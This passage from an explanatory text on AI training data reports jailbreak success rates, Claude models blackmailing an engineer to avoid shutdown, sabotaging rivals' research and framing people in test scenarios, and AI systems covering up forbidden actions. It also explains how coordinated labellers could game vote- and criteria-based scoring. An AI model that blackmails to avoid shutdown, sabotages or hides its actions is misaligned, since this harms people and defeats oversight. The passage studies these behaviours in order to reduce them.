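Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, though fine-tuning made little difference. Steering worked best when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, and the benefit shrank at higher percentages. Strong steering also made the 10% model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering had almost no such effect.

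The experiment also included 200 automatically optimised jailbreaks. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

These results weaken the case for deleting all abuse from pretraining data. They don't justify leaving it in the final round of fine-tuning, because the benefit appeared only after a later treatment. Li and colleagues also tested only small models and one kind of harm. A model can learn to recognise insults without learning anything dangerous, but detailed instructions for a crime are useful to a criminal even when the model recognises them. Tice and colleagues also see a role for filtering, such as removing detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect when it is being monitored.

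### Teaching reasons along with answers

To help a model recognise and avoid wrongdoing, a developer can train it on explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, an AI learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and can threaten to reveal the affair.

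The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
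| More of the same, with values discussed | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the 15% dataset showed the right action, yet training on it helped only a little. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. Training on advice was even more efficient, although the advice came from ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma, and the tests required the AI to act on its own. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misconduct.

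Most of the benefit came from careful rewriting. Claude drafted each piece of advice, reviewed it against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%. People often ask chatbots for advice about real dilemmas, and a developer could use those questions as training data, but the results suggest that training on the original replies would help much less than training on carefully revised ones.

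Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. In one comparison, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Stories helped much less in experiments by Tice and colleagues, who suggest that plot and scenery took up too much of the text. The stories from Kutasov's team described the characters' reasoning in more detail, which may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different models and tests.

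According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. But a good score on one test can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training.

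Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

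Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues found that some data carries over to new situations better than other data, and warned that their tests could not rule out misconduct elsewhere. Their work is a good guide to choosing between two datasets, but gives much less assurance about how a model will behave in untested situations.

### Turning the public's reasons into scoring rules

The training on ethical advice worked by bringing replies into line with a document that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic publishes the constitution for anyone to read and reuse, but its users don't vote on it. A developer could instead ask members of the public what counts as a good answer, and why. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe a method for this that they developed at OpenAI:

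1. **Choose contested prompts.** The researchers used invented requests on which people's values differ. One asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued.
2. **Collect rankings.** About 1,000 people from 19 countries saw up to 20 prompts each and ranked four possible responses to each prompt.
3. **Collect reasons.** For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own.
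4. **Clean the criteria.** Language models removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a demand to "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.
5. **Make two sets of rules.** The full set keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict. The core set keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible.
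6. **Score responses.** With the core set, the score is the share of criteria that a response meets. With the full set, each criterion that it meets adds

   r × n^(1/4)

   where r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest score a response could get.

The researchers tested the rules on new responses to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, and asked them to rank three responses to each prompt. When the rules gave one response a higher score than another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rules matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

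Individual choices are harder to predict because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one response, a rule that always picks the majority's favourite will be wrong about the other 40%. The predictions were more accurate when the scores were far apart, so a small difference in score is a poor reason to keep one example and discard another.

The core criteria can still conflict. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion was to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, and another was to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core criteria often reflect the dominant views among their participants. They offer the scores mainly for studying disagreement, and warn that training a model to maximise them could reward answers that merely satisfy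 a checklist and could amplify harmful criteria.

### One account of revenge

What a model learns can depend on the choice of method. In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her business partner stole her savings, and that a year later she phoned his new employer, pretended to be a former client and got him fired. She names the company and says she enjoyed every minute and regrets nothing.

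Her message contains no insults, threats or sexual content, so a toxicity filter would probably pass it. Some people would value it as an honest description of anger, while others would object that it makes cruelty look satisfying. Suppose 60% of possible labellers would call it bad and 40% acceptable.

**Majority vote.** If five randomly chosen people vote, the majority has a 68% chance of calling the message bad and a 32% chance of calling it acceptable. With 101 voters, the chance of a "bad" verdict rises to about 98%. The larger panel makes the result more predictable, but 40% of people still consider the message acceptable, and the label records neither their view nor anyone's reasons. The labeller error models described earlier don't solve this, because they assume that there is a true answer.

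Close questions are also the easiest to manipulate. If a share m of honest voters holds the majority view, a coordinated group voting the other way can reverse the expected result once its share of all voters exceeds

1 − 1 / (2m)

If 60% of honest voters agree, the group needs just over a sixth of all voters to outvote them, but if 95% agree, it needs more than 47%. A group that wants to change a model's morals would therefore do best to target disputed examples, where its votes would also look like ordinary disagreement.

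The developer could label each harm separately, asking whether the message threatens violence, identifies a private person, describes deception or urges others to take revenge. Labellers might find that it only identifies a private person and describes deception. The developer could then remove the company's name and keep the rest, an option that a single label of "bad" would not suggest.

But these labels leave out what people disagreed about. For example, none of them covers an objection to the woman's enjoyment of her revenge. The developer also has to decide what to do with the messages that get each label. Removing every message that describes deception would remove many detective stories. If any one of the four labels is enough to delete a message, and each has an independent false positive rate of 5%, the developer would delete about 19% of harmless messages.

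That rule also makes it easier to suppress data than to protect it. A group can remove accounts by people it dislikes by winning the vote on just one label, but to keep a harmful message in the data, it has to defeat every label that would otherwise apply.

Suppose 16 people rate written criteria for accounts of revenge, and the developer weights the criteria using the formula from CoVal's full set. Each criterion's weight is then twice its average rating, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

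| Criterion | Average rating | Weight | Does the account meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest about the writer's motives | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| Treats revenge as something to enjoy | −4 | −8 | Yes |
| Urges others to take revenge | −8 | −16 | No |

The account scores 12 − 8 = 4 before the final division. If the developer keeps everything with a positive score, the woman's message stays, and anyone can see why.

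Averages can still hide disagreement. If half the raters had scored the enjoyment criterion 8 and the other half −8, its average would be 0, the same as if nobody cared. Written criteria also favour people who can put their objections into words. And a writer could raise the score by adding an insincere apology, so the method might select accounts less honest than this one.

A coordinated group could exploit how the formula treats criteria that participants write themselves. In CoVal, each of these had only one rater, the participant who wrote it. One member of the group could add the criterion "makes lying to an employer look clever" and rate it −10. The fourth root of 1 is 1, so its weight would be −10, and the account's score would fall from 4 to −6. If four members instead joined the 16 honest raters and all rated the criterion about enjoyment −10, its weight would change only from −8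 to about −11, and the account would still pass.

The developer could prevent the easier attack by showing each new criterion to several randomly chosen people before counting it. Merging criteria that mean the same thing would also stop a group from adding one objection many times in different words.

A developer who can't settle the dispute could use the woman's message only as a prompt and write a new reply to it, much as Meta replaces the responses in some of its users' chats. If training adjusts the model only to imitate the reply, the model does not learn to write like her. People would still disagree about whether the reply should condemn what she did, sympathise with her or mostly ask questions. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the reply should include the reasons for its approach, whichever one the developer chooses.
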